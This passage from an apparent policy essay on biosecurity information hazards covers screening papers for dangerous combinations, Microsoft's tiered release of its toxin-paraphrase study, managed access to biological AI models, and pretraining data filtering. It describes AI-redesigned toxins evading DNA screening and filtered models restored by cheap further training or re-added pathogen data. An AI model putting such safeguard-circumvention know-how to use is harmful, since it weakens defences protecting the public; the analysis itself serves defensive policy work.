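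A committee could review 272 papers a year. If three experts each spent an hour on every paper, the work would take about 800 hours, less than half of a full-time job. But the workload grows quickly as the screening becomes less accurate. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, reports that AI models are up to 90% accurate at sorting abstracts for literature reviews, which is probably easier than judging danger. A program that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless papers would raise about 2,600 false alarms, nearly 300 for every hazardous paper it found.

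Experts who see dozens of false alarms for each real one may stop reading carefully. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of research automation, warns that human review can become perfunctory. Even attentive experts disagree. Godbold and colleagues asked three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, whether 22 papers on altered viruses described DGOF research. They were unanimous on 15 and split on seven. The most experienced specialist wrote an assessment first and the other two responded to it, so they probably agreed more than they would have independently. The results list one paper twice, once as unanimous and once as split.

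A wrong flag harms scientists, especially under a federal policy that can take away a researcher's funding for years. Journals have met a similar problem with software that looks for plagiarism and doctored images. Hosseini and Resnik (2025), in *Guidance needed for using artificial intelligence to screen journal submissions for misconduct*, warn of unfounded allegations and want people to check every suspected case. Sharma and colleagues concede that others could use their tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. Of the uses they suggest, the safest is probably helping university biosafety committees decide which submissions their experts should read first, because a false alarm would take some of an expert's time but wouldn't harm the author.

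### Why nobody can check every combination

All of these programs screen one paper at a time, as a journal editor does, but faster. None would flag five papers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. This is mass screening, whereas a review of the corpus would have to examine how papers combine.

Checking every combination of papers is not feasible. One year's 26,356 preprints form about 350 million pairs, 3 trillion triples and 100 billion billion sets of five. At a hundredth of a cent per combination, checking the pairs would cost about $35,000, the triples $300 million and the sets of five far more than the world's entire wealth. False alarms would be an even bigger problem. A program that wrongly flagged one harmless combination in a million would raise about 350 false alarms on the pairs and 3 million on the triples. These figures leave out papers from earlier years.

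A reviewer can avoid most of the arithmetic by starting with a harmful result, listing the pieces it would need, and searching the archive for each one. Fifty harmful results with five pieces each would take 250 searches. But this finds only dangers that somebody has already imagined, and the mousepox result surprised the people who did the experiment. The reviewer's list of results and pieces would itself be sensitive.

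### Comparing each new paper with the archive

Reviewers could also start from the new manuscript. Software would retrieve, say, the fifty most relevant earlier papers, and a model would assess whether the new one supplies something they lack. For bioRxiv, this would take about 1.3 million comparisons a year, which is affordable. An editor applying the marginal test would then at least know what the rest of the literature contains.

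Reading full texts is no longer the main obstacle. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026) describes Starling, a system that extracts biomedical data from the text and tables of 20 million papers. Starling can't read figures, and it records every paper's claims without checking them, so it would record a mistaken result as a sound one. Its developers are licensed to use the papers but not to share them, and a reviewing body would need similar permission from publishers.

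Finding the right fifty papers is harder. Journals already check manuscripts against an archive for plagiarism, but these checks detect similar text. A security reviewer needs to find papers that each supply information the others lack, and these may come from different fields and share hardly any vocabulary.

The closest published method comes from research on generating scientific ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a program that breaks machine-learning papers into small ideas and searches for combinations that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of. Its developers have kept it to literatures where recombining ideas carries little risk. The program cannot distinguish combinations that scientists have overlooked from those they avoid for safety reasons, and in biology it might turn up the latter. There appears to be no published trial in which reviewers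 compared new biology manuscripts with the archive to find dangerous combinations.

### Watching a topic for a threshold

An agency could instead keep a tally for each worrying topic and tighten review when the public literature passes some threshold. In the five-paper example, reviewers would treat manuscripts as routine while A, B and C appeared. Once D was published, an expert would read every new manuscript on the topic, so E would not be cleared just because it looked modest.

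Schuerger and colleagues have shown that the literature can be mapped. Their classifier found about 7,000 papers on strengthening or weakening pathogens, published between 2000 and mid-2022. But they made the map to inform regulation and didn't propose a threshold for review, and nobody seems to have tested one. A threshold based on the number of papers would work poorly because the most-studied diseases would reach it first. About a quarter of the papers on the map concerned vaccine development. The agency would need to count missing pieces, which requires someone to know what the pieces are. It would also have to decide how many pieces are too many. Experts would disagree about that, and the officials with 500 missile silos could not settle the same question.

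### Testing what a system can assemble

The most direct method is to ask an AI system to assemble some result from the existing archive, then add the new manuscript and ask again. The difference between the two attempts is what the manuscript adds for a reader with that system.

The test needs far fewer attempts for the manuscripts that matter most than for those that hardly matter. In the five-paper example, a strong searcher's chance of finding everything rises from 0 to 0.59 when a manuscript is the only source of E. Ten attempts with the manuscript and ten without would usually be enough to show this. When a manuscript repeats a published E, the chance rises only from 0.59 to 0.65, and detecting that would take about 1,100 attempts with the manuscript and as many without.

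Such a test works better for new manuscripts than for old papers. A model may have learned an old paper's contents during training, in which case removing the paper from the archive won't remove the knowledge. The result would also hold only for the system the testers used, and a better one might need fewer hints.

The testers could practise on harmless material. Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that EvolutionaryScale uses peaceful tasks as stand-ins when it evaluates its protein models. A tester could likewise choose a vaccine technique whose steps are spread across several papers and measure how well the method detects the paper that supplies the last step. This would show whether the method works, but not whether a particular manuscript is dangerous. No journal, preprint server or agency appears to have published such a trial on incoming manuscripts.

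### Periodic audits

A government could also ask a small team to spend a few months each year finding out what a capable person could assemble in a given field. The FBI's 1982 exercise was an early version, using released government records. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization, surveys new tools, services and laws where AI meets biology. It covers a whole field but does not test what someone could assemble from the field's papers.

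No audit of combinations in the biological literature seems to be public. This is weaker evidence that none has been done than it would be for the other methods, because a government that had done one would have good reason to keep it secret.

Unlike checks on new manuscripts, an audit can reveal that a better search tool has made an old set of papers dangerous. Auditors would therefore need to repeat the work when AI systems improve, which now happens several times a year.

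### Who would keep the findings?

A reviewer who finds a dangerous combination spread across five papers also puts it together, in a single document that lists the pieces and explains why they matter. If that document leaked, it would give an attacker part of a plan and help a weak searcher at least as much as a review article that brings all five pieces together.

Lists of individually worrying papers carry a milder version of this risk. Sharma and colleagues say they release their annotated dataset so that others can verify and improve the work. Agreement between their runs was so low that an attacker would probably learn little more from the dataset than from a keyword search. A more accurate list would be a better guide to dangerous papers, so the case for publishing it would be weaker. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 tests of how AI agents assess biosecurity risks, includes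 only two paired examples in its public release and restricts access to the rest.

One reply to the objection is that outsiders may find the combination anyway. Suppose reviewers discover that an unpublished manuscript contains E, the only missing piece, and persuade everyone involved not to release it. Without the review, the paper would have been published and a strong searcher would have had a 0.59 chance of finding the whole set. With the review, the chance is zero unless the reviewers' report leaks. Assuming the searcher is certain to succeed after a leak, the review lowers the risk as long as the chance of a leak is below 0.59. For a weak searcher, that threshold falls to 0.0024, and few institutions could promise that a leak is less likely than that.

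Better AI search therefore strengthens the case for screening. But the calculation assumes that outsiders are already trying to assemble this particular set. If nobody else would think of the combination, almost any chance of a leak is too high. Reviewers would do better to start with well-known dangers and avoid open-ended searches for surprises, even though they would most like to learn about the surprises.

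A review could also store less information by recording only whether the editor should send a manuscript to an expert, and not the papers the program compared or its reasoning. But nobody could then check whether the program was right, and an author could hardly contest a refusal without that evidence.

Deciding who should keep a reviewer's files is harder than deciding what to keep. Journals and universities are used to sharing information, and few are equipped to protect secrets. Slides from a National Academies presentation on information hazards mention cybersecurity, legal discovery and FOIA, and a breach, a lawsuit or a FOIA request could make those files public. The slides also recommend that mixed teams of "technologists and devious bastards" do the searching, which would make the findings both better and more dangerous.

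A government body is in a stronger legal position. American officials usually can't classify five papers by university scientists, but the executive order covers information that the government produces, so a synthesis by a government team would qualify if it met the other conditions. At the National Academies workshop, Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that risky experiments could take place under strict controls in government facilities. The same arrangement would suit a review of the corpus, but it would make the review less accountable, because an editor would be advised to refuse a paper for reasons that neither the editor nor the author could see. Pozen wanted judges to examine this kind of mosaic claim more closely. A few editors and outside scientists with security clearances could at least check that the reasons were sound.

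Software companies have long dealt with findings like these. A researcher who discovers a flaw tells the company and publishes after the company has fixed it. Diggans said that a standard framework for software vulnerabilities gave Twist Bioscience a useful start in assessing its work with Microsoft but missed risks specific to biology. He wanted more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has since drafted a working paper on managing research findings that are hazardous in themselves. The comparison with software works well for a flaw in DNA screening, which a company can fix in weeks or months, but badly for a gap in vaccines, which might take years to close while the finding stayed unpublished.

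Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating hazards before scientific work begins and disclosing information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. To apply this to the corpus, reviewers would choose who will hold the findings before searching, and would tell the people who can build a defense before anyone else. If nobody can identify those people, the reviewers should probably not run the search.

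### What can anyone do about papers that are already public?

A review may find that everything in the set was published years ago. Publishers can remove a paper from their own sites, but copies survive, and a notice that cites security would show readers which paper to look for. Quiet removal is more likely to work for an obscure dataset in a single repository than for an article that thousands of people have downloaded. Removing one source would achieve little if others contain the same information.

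If one piece is still missing, reviewers can concentrate on manuscripts that might supply it. Helping editors identify which new papers to stop may be the best use of a review of old ones.

Even if the literature already contains everything needed to cause harm, the findings of a screen can help people who control materials. Since 2005, Godbold and his collaborators have used US government funding to collect genetic sequences that published experiments have linked to disease or poisoning. The collection now includes thousands of sequences and is meant to help DNA manufacturers recognize dangerous orders. It is the closest thing to a continuing review of the literature for danger, although its compilers study papers one by one and don't look for combinations. They have done this without asking any journal to withdraw a paper.

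Such a collection helps only if manufacturers use it, and screening is voluntary in the United States. According to NTI, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in February 2026, would make screening compulsory. NTI also reports that analysts see a weakness in the bill's reliance on comparing orders with known sequences, because AI design tools can produce a working sequence that resembles none of them.

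## Can dangerous methods be published to some readers and not others?

The scientists who showed that AI-designed proteins could evade DNA screening had to decide how much of their work to publish. In 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used freely available AI tools to rewrite a known toxin, changing its sequence while trying to preserve its shape. Thousands of the rewritten versions got past the screening software of two large DNA manufacturers. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's summary of the work, the team then tested and patched screening software with four companies. Other scientists would need the details to repeat the tests, but those details would also show an attacker which sequences the software had missed.

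The team chose tiered access, which means releasing work in layers, with stricter conditions on the riskier layers. *Science* published the article in October 2025, but readers who also want the sensitive data or code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Horvitz writes in Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team knows of no leading journal that had formally endorsed this kind of arrangement for hazardous information before.

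### How Microsoft divided the study

The team applied the marginal test to each part of the work rather than to the whole, asking what a malicious reader could do with that part and whether publishing it would change the risk. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said in a Microsoft Research podcast that this let the team publish more, because much of the material would have given an attacker nothing new. The open article describes the tests and compares the screening tools before and after the patches.

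The team sorted the rest into three tiers. The lowest tier holds the rewritten protein sequences, which would save an attacker the trouble of generating them. The next tier adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, which Alexanian thought would make an attacker's life "quite a bit easier." The highest tier holds the complete code. Horvitz's written account differs in that it starts lower, with low-risk summaries.

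Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said the team borrowed from DNA manufacturers' customer checks and focused on what should rule a person out. Someone with a recognizable institution and a reason for asking should get access without much difficulty, as should someone who can explain why they currently have no institution. Successful applicants sign an agreement written for the material they will receive, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

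IBBIS sends anyone it turns down a list of the reasons and invites a reply. Neither account mentions an appeal to anyone outside IBBIS. The arrangement provides for IBBIS to release the material once the risk has subsided, and for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment meant to fund the program permanently, but the published descriptions do not give the amount.

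There seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long a decision takes. Alexanian hoped that a number of people would get access and that those who didn't would explain what had gone wrong. More than a year after the article appeared, outsiders can't tell whether scientists use the route or give up on it.

The team has used it again, though. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut the rewritten sequences into short fragments and ran them through the patched software. Two of the four tools still recognized fragments of 50 DNA letters reliably, and upgrades improved the other two. Readers must ask IBBIS for the supplementary data, which include each tool's results for the fragments. The article also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current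 design tools may not be able to make a protein that both works and evades patched software. Such evidence could justify opening access to some of the older material.

### What happened to the cautious reviewers

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience described this project at the National Academies workshop, saying that reviewers disagreed widely and that the most cautious had outsized influence. He was describing an earlier version, which the team posted as a preprint in December 2024. At that stage, reviewers who worried about a passage could ask the team to delete it but had no milder option.

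The referees at *Science*, by contrast, asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had withheld. Horvitz says this gave the team the idea of a permanent gatekeeper. Other developers of biological AI had already found the preprint more convincing than papers on the subject that offered little data. Alexanian says the final article restored a lot of information left out of the preprint. Tiered access may have let the team publish more detail openly, because a cautious reviewer could now ask the team to restrict a detail instead of removing it.

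The arrangement was slow to set up, however. Wittmann recalled that the companies patched the original flaw within a week or two and the team wrote its first paper within a month, but that the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that people needed a shared vocabulary for information hazards so that they "don't talk past each other." Wittmann hopes that later teams can copy the arrangement and save most of that time.

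### Why nobody managed this with the bird flu papers

In 2011 the journals had no such gatekeeper. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had already described his altered H5N1 virus at a conference in Malta that September. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment. On December 20 the US government announced the NSABB's unanimous advice to publish the general conclusions of both papers without the details that would let somebody repeat the work. Federal officials began planning a way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them.

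They never found an authority to run such a scheme, and the Dutch government tried to apply its export controls to the research. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 favored full publication. On March 30, after reviewing revised versions of both manuscripts, the NSABB voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The board explained that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the research, and that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance of the virus. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

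The flu papers were also harder to split into public and restricted parts than Microsoft's study. The withheld mutations mattered most to people watching for dangerous strains in birds, who worked in laboratories and health ministries all over the world. IBBIS probably serves a much smaller group, mainly specialists in DNA screening. A list of mutations is also short enough to pass on in a telephone call, unlike a large dataset or a body of code.

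Lewis and colleagues count nature among the "bad actors" in this case. Withholding the mutations might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder anyone watching for natural strains that were acquiring them. Of the 860 people with confirmed H5N1 infections between 2003 and early 2018, 454 died. They also warn that a late attempt at secrecy can be worse than none, because a public quarrel over a paper shows bad actors which methods experts fear most.

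### The toxin whose sequence stayed secret

Two 2013 papers on a botulinum toxin withheld its gene sequence at their authors' own request, so they caused no public fight of that kind. One paper reported that the gene differed substantially from those of the seven known toxin types, and the other that existing antitoxins did not neutralize the toxin. The journal agreed to leave the sequence out until someone developed an antitoxin that worked.

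That was a sensible condition for later release, but other laboratories couldn't check whether it had been met without the toxin or its sequence. The sequence became public a little over a year later, after other scientists had obtained the strain. They concluded that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that the existing antitoxin against one of them neutralized it, so the danger that had prompted the secrecy was smaller than it had appeared.

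Lewis and colleagues quote a later commentary that calls it unethical to impede research competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives." Whatever the discoverers' motives, the arrangement looks like a mistake because they controlled the strain and could therefore decide whether rival laboratories could check their claim. An outside custodian largely removes that conflict of interest. IBBIS is not entirely an outsider to the Microsoft study, since Alexanian is one of its authors, which is a reason to want independent members on the committee that reviews requests.

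### Deciding what to withhold

Lewis and colleagues concluded from cases like these that scientists should predict which projects are likely to produce hazardous information, estimate how much it would help people with good and bad intentions, and release it in the way that puts those with bad intentions at the greatest disadvantage. By this reasoning, the botulinum sequence probably deserved at least limited release. The worst plausible outcome was a new terror weapon that even government weapons programs would have struggled to spread widely, and defenders stood to gain a good deal. The mousepox result could have helped somebody create a vaccine-resistant smallpox, so Lewis and colleagues would want much better reasons to publish it.

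They also offer some rules of thumb. The hardest piece of a puzzle to discover is the most dangerous to publish, and it may be a general technique or a practical knack rather than an experimental result. Information is especially useful to attackers if it can replace something they lack, such as money or equipment. A method may also become more dangerous as the technology it relies on gets cheaper, so reviewers should consider likely future risks as well as current ones.

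Whether to publish a fact that is easy to rediscover depends on who the attackers are. Scientists can share it if the attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably know it already. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing it may help some of them past a step they could not have managed alone. AI weakens the case for withholding such facts, because a novice who can rediscover them with a model's help does not need them published. Withholding then makes sense mainly for facts that a model can't work out either.

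The principles don't specify who should apply them or when. The RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar approach into a procedure for an institution. While a team is drafting its proposal, the lead scientist fills in a form on whether the project is likely to produce an information hazard. The team completes a second form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the midpoint of the project. At the end, the team fills in both forms again, and reviewers compare the answers with the earlier ones.

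Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse from one to five each, then look up the two scores in a grid. Low-risk projects go ahead as usual. A high-risk project may continue while the team holds back methods or data, and in rare cases the institution may stop the work. The institution's leaders make these decisions with advice from an independent review body. Atanda and colleagues tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of RAND's own projects.

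The working paper's risk categories still need to be reconciled, since its summary has four, including a "critical" one, and its guidance chapter has three. A scientist who answers "no" to the opening question can skip the rest of the first form. This keeps the paperwork light for harmless projects, but like journal checklists, it relies on the person who may be least likely to see the problem. Repeating the forms at the end should catch some unexpected problems. Atanda and colleagues wrote the procedure for research that produces information, such as policy studies and work on AI, and warn that laboratories would have to adapt it.

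### Who should be allowed to use a dangerous tool?

An institution that restricts access to something needs rules for who can have it. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose such rules for NTI, based on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The rules cover AI models trained on biological data, which developers often release alongside a paper. A developer assigns a model to one of four levels according to its potential for misuse. A model can move up a level if it was trained on new experimental data that nobody else has, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or can handle many different organisms.

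Access also depends on what the user receives. A user who downloads a model can alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. If the user instead reaches it through an application programming interface (API), the model stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can watch for odd patterns and refuse some requests. The rules for API access are therefore one step looser than those for downloads at every level above the lowest.

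| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many kinds of protein or genome, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy | The same users, if they have a reason | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
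| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same users, if a specific project requires it | Identified users with a reason |

For the lightest check, a developer confirms an applicant's email address or telephone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. An applicant who must also give a reason for wanting access might show identification or take a video call, and point to publications or conference talks. If the access is for a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or contact one of the applicant's colleagues. Some DNA manufacturers ask for more than this before they fill a risky order, which may include a signature from the customer's biosafety officer.

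Several organizations already give some users more access than others, or plan to. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model, on its servers, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights. Biohub, which offers biological AI models on its platform, requires scientists to apply if they want to work with restricted keywords or sequences, and a decision may take up to 30 days (*Request for Research Access*). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, plans to check users of its data and AI tools more strictly as the risk rises (CEPI).

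*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives a further reason to check the people making requests. Developers often try to block dangerous requests by their content, but nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar protein will do, so a filter may miss the dangerous ones. The paper proposes three tiers of identity checks modeled on the anti-money-laundering rules that banks follow.

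An API can restrict access to a model because users get answers without getting the model itself. Laboratory methods have no exact equivalent, since a scientist who has read the instructions knows them. The closest example in Carter and Butchello's case studies is a detailed model of epidemics at a US national laboratory. Federal agencies ask about a scenario, the laboratory's staff run it, and the staff brief the agencies on the results. A custodian could similarly carry out some experiments for approved scientists and report only the results. For most biology, though, a restricted method will have to be a document that approved readers promise not to share.

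### Can other scientists still check the work?

Most journals and many funders require authors to release their data and tools. Carter and Butchello report that several interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. The group with the epidemic model found very few journals that would publish its results while the model stayed closed.

Horvitz answers that tiered access still lets approved scientists replicate and extend the Microsoft study. Carter and Butchello similarly want custodians to accept peer review and replication as good reasons for access. They add that a reader who only wants to judge a new modeling technique may need just the code.

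These replies work if approval is quick and the agreement is not too strict. But a scientist who finds a mistake in restricted data may be unable to show anyone the evidence without breaking a promise of secrecy. The agreement could let the custodian pass such evidence to the journal's referees. The botulinum case shows the risk of leaving this out, since the original claims stood until outsiders could test them.

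### Who gets left out, and who pays?

Carter and Butchello concede that checks on affiliation tend to count against scientists at new or poorly funded organizations, particularly in the Global South. They suggest flexible criteria, free or cheap access, and having a person review applications that an automatic check would reject. They also argue that APIs can make access fairer than open release does, because a laboratory without powerful computers or specialist programmers can do little with a model it has downloaded. This reasoning is good for software but poor for data or written methods, because a scientist who has the file can read it without those resources.

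Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that scientists with fewer resources could help design the rules. International users may distrust a platform run by the US government, even if it treats them well. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that an interest in sensitive research could lose them funding or expose them to intimidation. American scientists have more reason to worry about losing funding now that federal policy can cut it off for years.

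Someone also has to pay for the checks, the computers and the lawyers. One of the case studies describes an unnamed small international organization, evidently very like IBBIS, that expected to spend staff time on every applicant and legal fees on its agreements. National laboratories reported no such difficulty because they already employ the necessary people. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the workshop that independent academics and small companies cannot afford these systems and that government funders would have to help. Carter and Butchello would like funders to support shared platforms, so that each laboratory would not have to build its own.

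Microsoft's endowment solved the problem for one study. A university group with a worrying dataset has no such funding, and may reasonably decide that publishing everything or nothing is cheaper than managing requests for decades. Anthony Gitter argued at the workshop for openness by default, with controlled access only where there is a very specific need. That would at least keep restricted datasets few enough for a small number of custodians to manage.

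### Leaks and false credentials

Any approved reader could leak the material, carelessly or on purpose. In the five-piece example, suppose that piece E exists only in a restricted tier and that each approved scientist has a 1% chance of leaking it. If ten scientists have access, the chance of a leak is just under 10%, and a strong searcher has about a 6% chance of obtaining all five pieces, assuming that a leaked copy is as easy to find as a published paper. If a hundred scientists have access, the chance of a leak is 63%, and the searcher's chance rises to about 37%, compared with 59% if piece E were published openly.

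A restricted tier still offers some protection when it leaks fairly often, but it protects less as it admits more people, and fairness and replication are both reasons to admit more. A custodian can reduce this conflict by giving each applicant only the parts they need, as IBBIS does with its tiers. Carter and Butchello suggest licenses that forbid further sharing of models on the two highest levels, or systems that let scientists use a model without being able to copy it. Signed agreements will deter careless professionals more than people who are determined to steal.

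The checks are also better at stopping novices than trained scientists working for a government. A novice with no institution and no publications would have trouble explaining why they need a restricted dataset. A trained scientist in a state weapons program might have a real university post, a list of papers and a plausible project. The scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 report were working researchers, and one of their documents was a grant application, the sort of evidence a custodian would ask to see. Because AI seems to help novices most, a barrier that stops mainly novices is still useful, but it would be wrong to count on it against governments.

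### When another paper supplies the missing method

A withheld method stays secret only until another laboratory publishes it. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that somebody does, the chance that the method is still secret after five years is only about one in three, even if its custodian never makes a mistake. The bird flu dispute started with this problem. Two laboratories had reached the same general conclusion and sent their papers to different journals, so redacting only one of the papers would have achieved little.

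Microsoft's restricted code has a similar weakness. The team assembled it from open-source tools, and Alexanian argued for restricting it because, without the code, an attacker would have to set up the whole process without help. The restricted tier is therefore worth having for as long as putting the tools together is difficult. But AI agents can now run some biological design software, and a better agent might rebuild the process from the description in the open article. A custodian could check this by asking a current AI system to reconstruct the restricted material from public sources. If it succeeded, the custodian would have little reason to keep making scientists apply for access.

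Authors and editors also set the tiers one paper at a time, so in the five-piece example they would restrict E only if someone noticed that it completed the set, and tiered access doesn't help an editor notice that. If someone did, restricting E would be better than refusing it, because legitimate scientists could still use it. Access also can't easily be tightened later. IBBIS can open a tier when a risk subsides, but an author who published E openly can't take it back when a later paper makes it dangerous.

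Two releases that each seem safe can together make a private model available. Carter and Butchello explain that a skilled user with enough computing power can recreate a model from its code and training data, even if the developer has kept the finished model private. One laboratory might publish its code and restrict its data, while another publishes similar data for an unrelated purpose. Both would have followed the rules, but together they would have released what a user needs to recreate the model.

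According to Atanda and colleagues, al-Qaeda's deputy leader began an anthrax program after studying Western biomedical books and journals, and copied methods from articles in three journals. The program never led to an attack. Each journal could have restricted only its own article, and would have had no particular reason to do so.

Lewis and colleagues suggested a less restrictive form of tiered access, in which scientists publish everything but don't point out how it could be misused, or write in jargon that only professionals can follow. They recognized that this protection might not last as science became more accessible. AI models that explain technical language to anyone who asks have removed much of the protection that remained.

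Custodians could control access better by working together. EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, argues that AI models that combine data from different repositories have made coordinated access controls necessary for the first time. If five custodians each hold one piece, a person could apply to all five without anyone noticing. A single custodian could see that the same applicant had requested several pieces that fit together, much as a well-designed database tracks what each user has already learned.

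IBBIS already holds data from two articles by the Microsoft team, and Alexanian said IBBIS was talking to other groups about doing the same for theirs. IBBIS could start keeping such a record while its collection is small. The record would cover only restricted material, so IBBIS would still have to find out what each new piece adds to the open literature. The record would also show which scientists had asked for which dangerous information, so IBBIS would have to guard it as closely as the data.

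## Should some data be kept out of the literature that AI systems learn from?

A custodian such as IBBIS can restrict a method because somebody can identify the file that contains it. Data are harder to restrict because an AI model can train on thousands of laboratory measurements and learn a pattern that appears in no single one of them. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that biological models need so much data because biologists mostly don't know the rules of the systems they study. A chess program can use the rules of chess, but a biological model has to find the patterns in large datasets.

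Suppose, with invented numbers, that some pattern in proteins shifts a measurement by 0.1 units, while the random error in one measurement is typically 1 unit. One record is almost useless for detecting the pattern. The average of 10,000 records has a typical error of 0.01 units, so the pattern is easy to detect. A reviewer who applied the marginal test to each record would pass all 10,000, because adding or removing any one hardly changes the error.

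In the five-paper example, an editor could protect the whole set by withholding the only source of one piece. Here, withholding half the records raises the error only from 0.01 to 0.014, and a reviewer would have to withhold 99% of them to make the error as large as the pattern. Real models learn many patterns at once and don't simply take averages, but the same problem arises, so a useful rule has to cover a whole kind of data. Developers can leave that kind of data out of training, which they call filtering, or the scientists who produce it can limit who receives it.

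### Leaving viruses out of protein models

For the open version of its protein model, ESM3, EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the federal select agent list, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The company then tested how well the model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The filtered model averaged 0.17 on viral proteins, compared with 0.28 for a similar unfiltered model, and 0.45 on other proteins, compared with 0.46.

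Most biologists therefore lost little, but those who work on viruses lost a lot. Vaccine designers need predictions about viral proteins, and so do scientists who turn harmless viruses into carriers for gene therapy. The National Academies consider this the main objection to filtering. Nobody can tell in advance which records help a model predict that a virus will become more virulent and which help it predict that a vaccine ingredient is safe, so developers have to exclude large amounts of data, and the model loses both abilities.

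In October 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and SecureBio published a larger test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations (plausible range 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other proteins.

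In the largest model, however, the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened these predictions for only one family, the retroviruses. When they excluded only some virus families, a mid-sized model generally lost little ability on the others. This suggests that a narrow rule about one family need not damage research on the rest.

Filtering was also cheap to undo. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models predict properties of viral proteins, rather than any ability to cause harm, and they did not count the cost of finding the sequences. For protein models that cost is small, because most of the relevant data are public.

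Someone has already restored excluded data to a model outside a controlled study. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that within a month of the model's publication, a user had put pathogen data back and posted the altered model online. So filtering protects an openly released model only while other people can't easily get the missing data.

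### Filtering the text that a language model reads

Language models learn from prose, including scientific papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether filtering the training data would work. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list of keywords, about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version also used a trained classifier to keep some of the harmless biology that the keywords had flagged.

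O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, so they couldn't compare the options for clues, those trained on filtered data did about as well as chance. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. That was more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training could resist. The researchers expected false information to work even better, so they had an AI model rewrite scientific documents with errors and trained on those. The false documents brought no clear benefit, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores.

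Ten thousand steps is still not much of a barrier, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues think good training documents would be harder to obtain than computing time, because the harmless documents and questions they used cost over $200,000 to make. But Sharma and colleagues' screen of bioRxiv showed that AI models can now sort papers by topic cheaply, so collecting documents has probably become cheaper.

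Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, have since improved on these methods by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A document-level filter loses a lot of good text when it discards a document, and it may leave dangerous fragments in the documents it keeps. Rathi and Radford recall that developers could get basic French from an early language model whose training data seemed to contain none.

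In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter a subject out of the training data and also actively suppress it during training. They tested this on ordinary medical knowledge. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to keep the knowledge available to people who need it. They train a model so that it stores what it learns about virology, for example, in a separate module, which a company can switch off for the public and leave on for approved scientists. With the module off, the model behaves much like one trained on filtered data. This suits a model that stays on the company's own computers, because anyone who downloaded the complete model would have the module too.

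### A filtered model can still look things up

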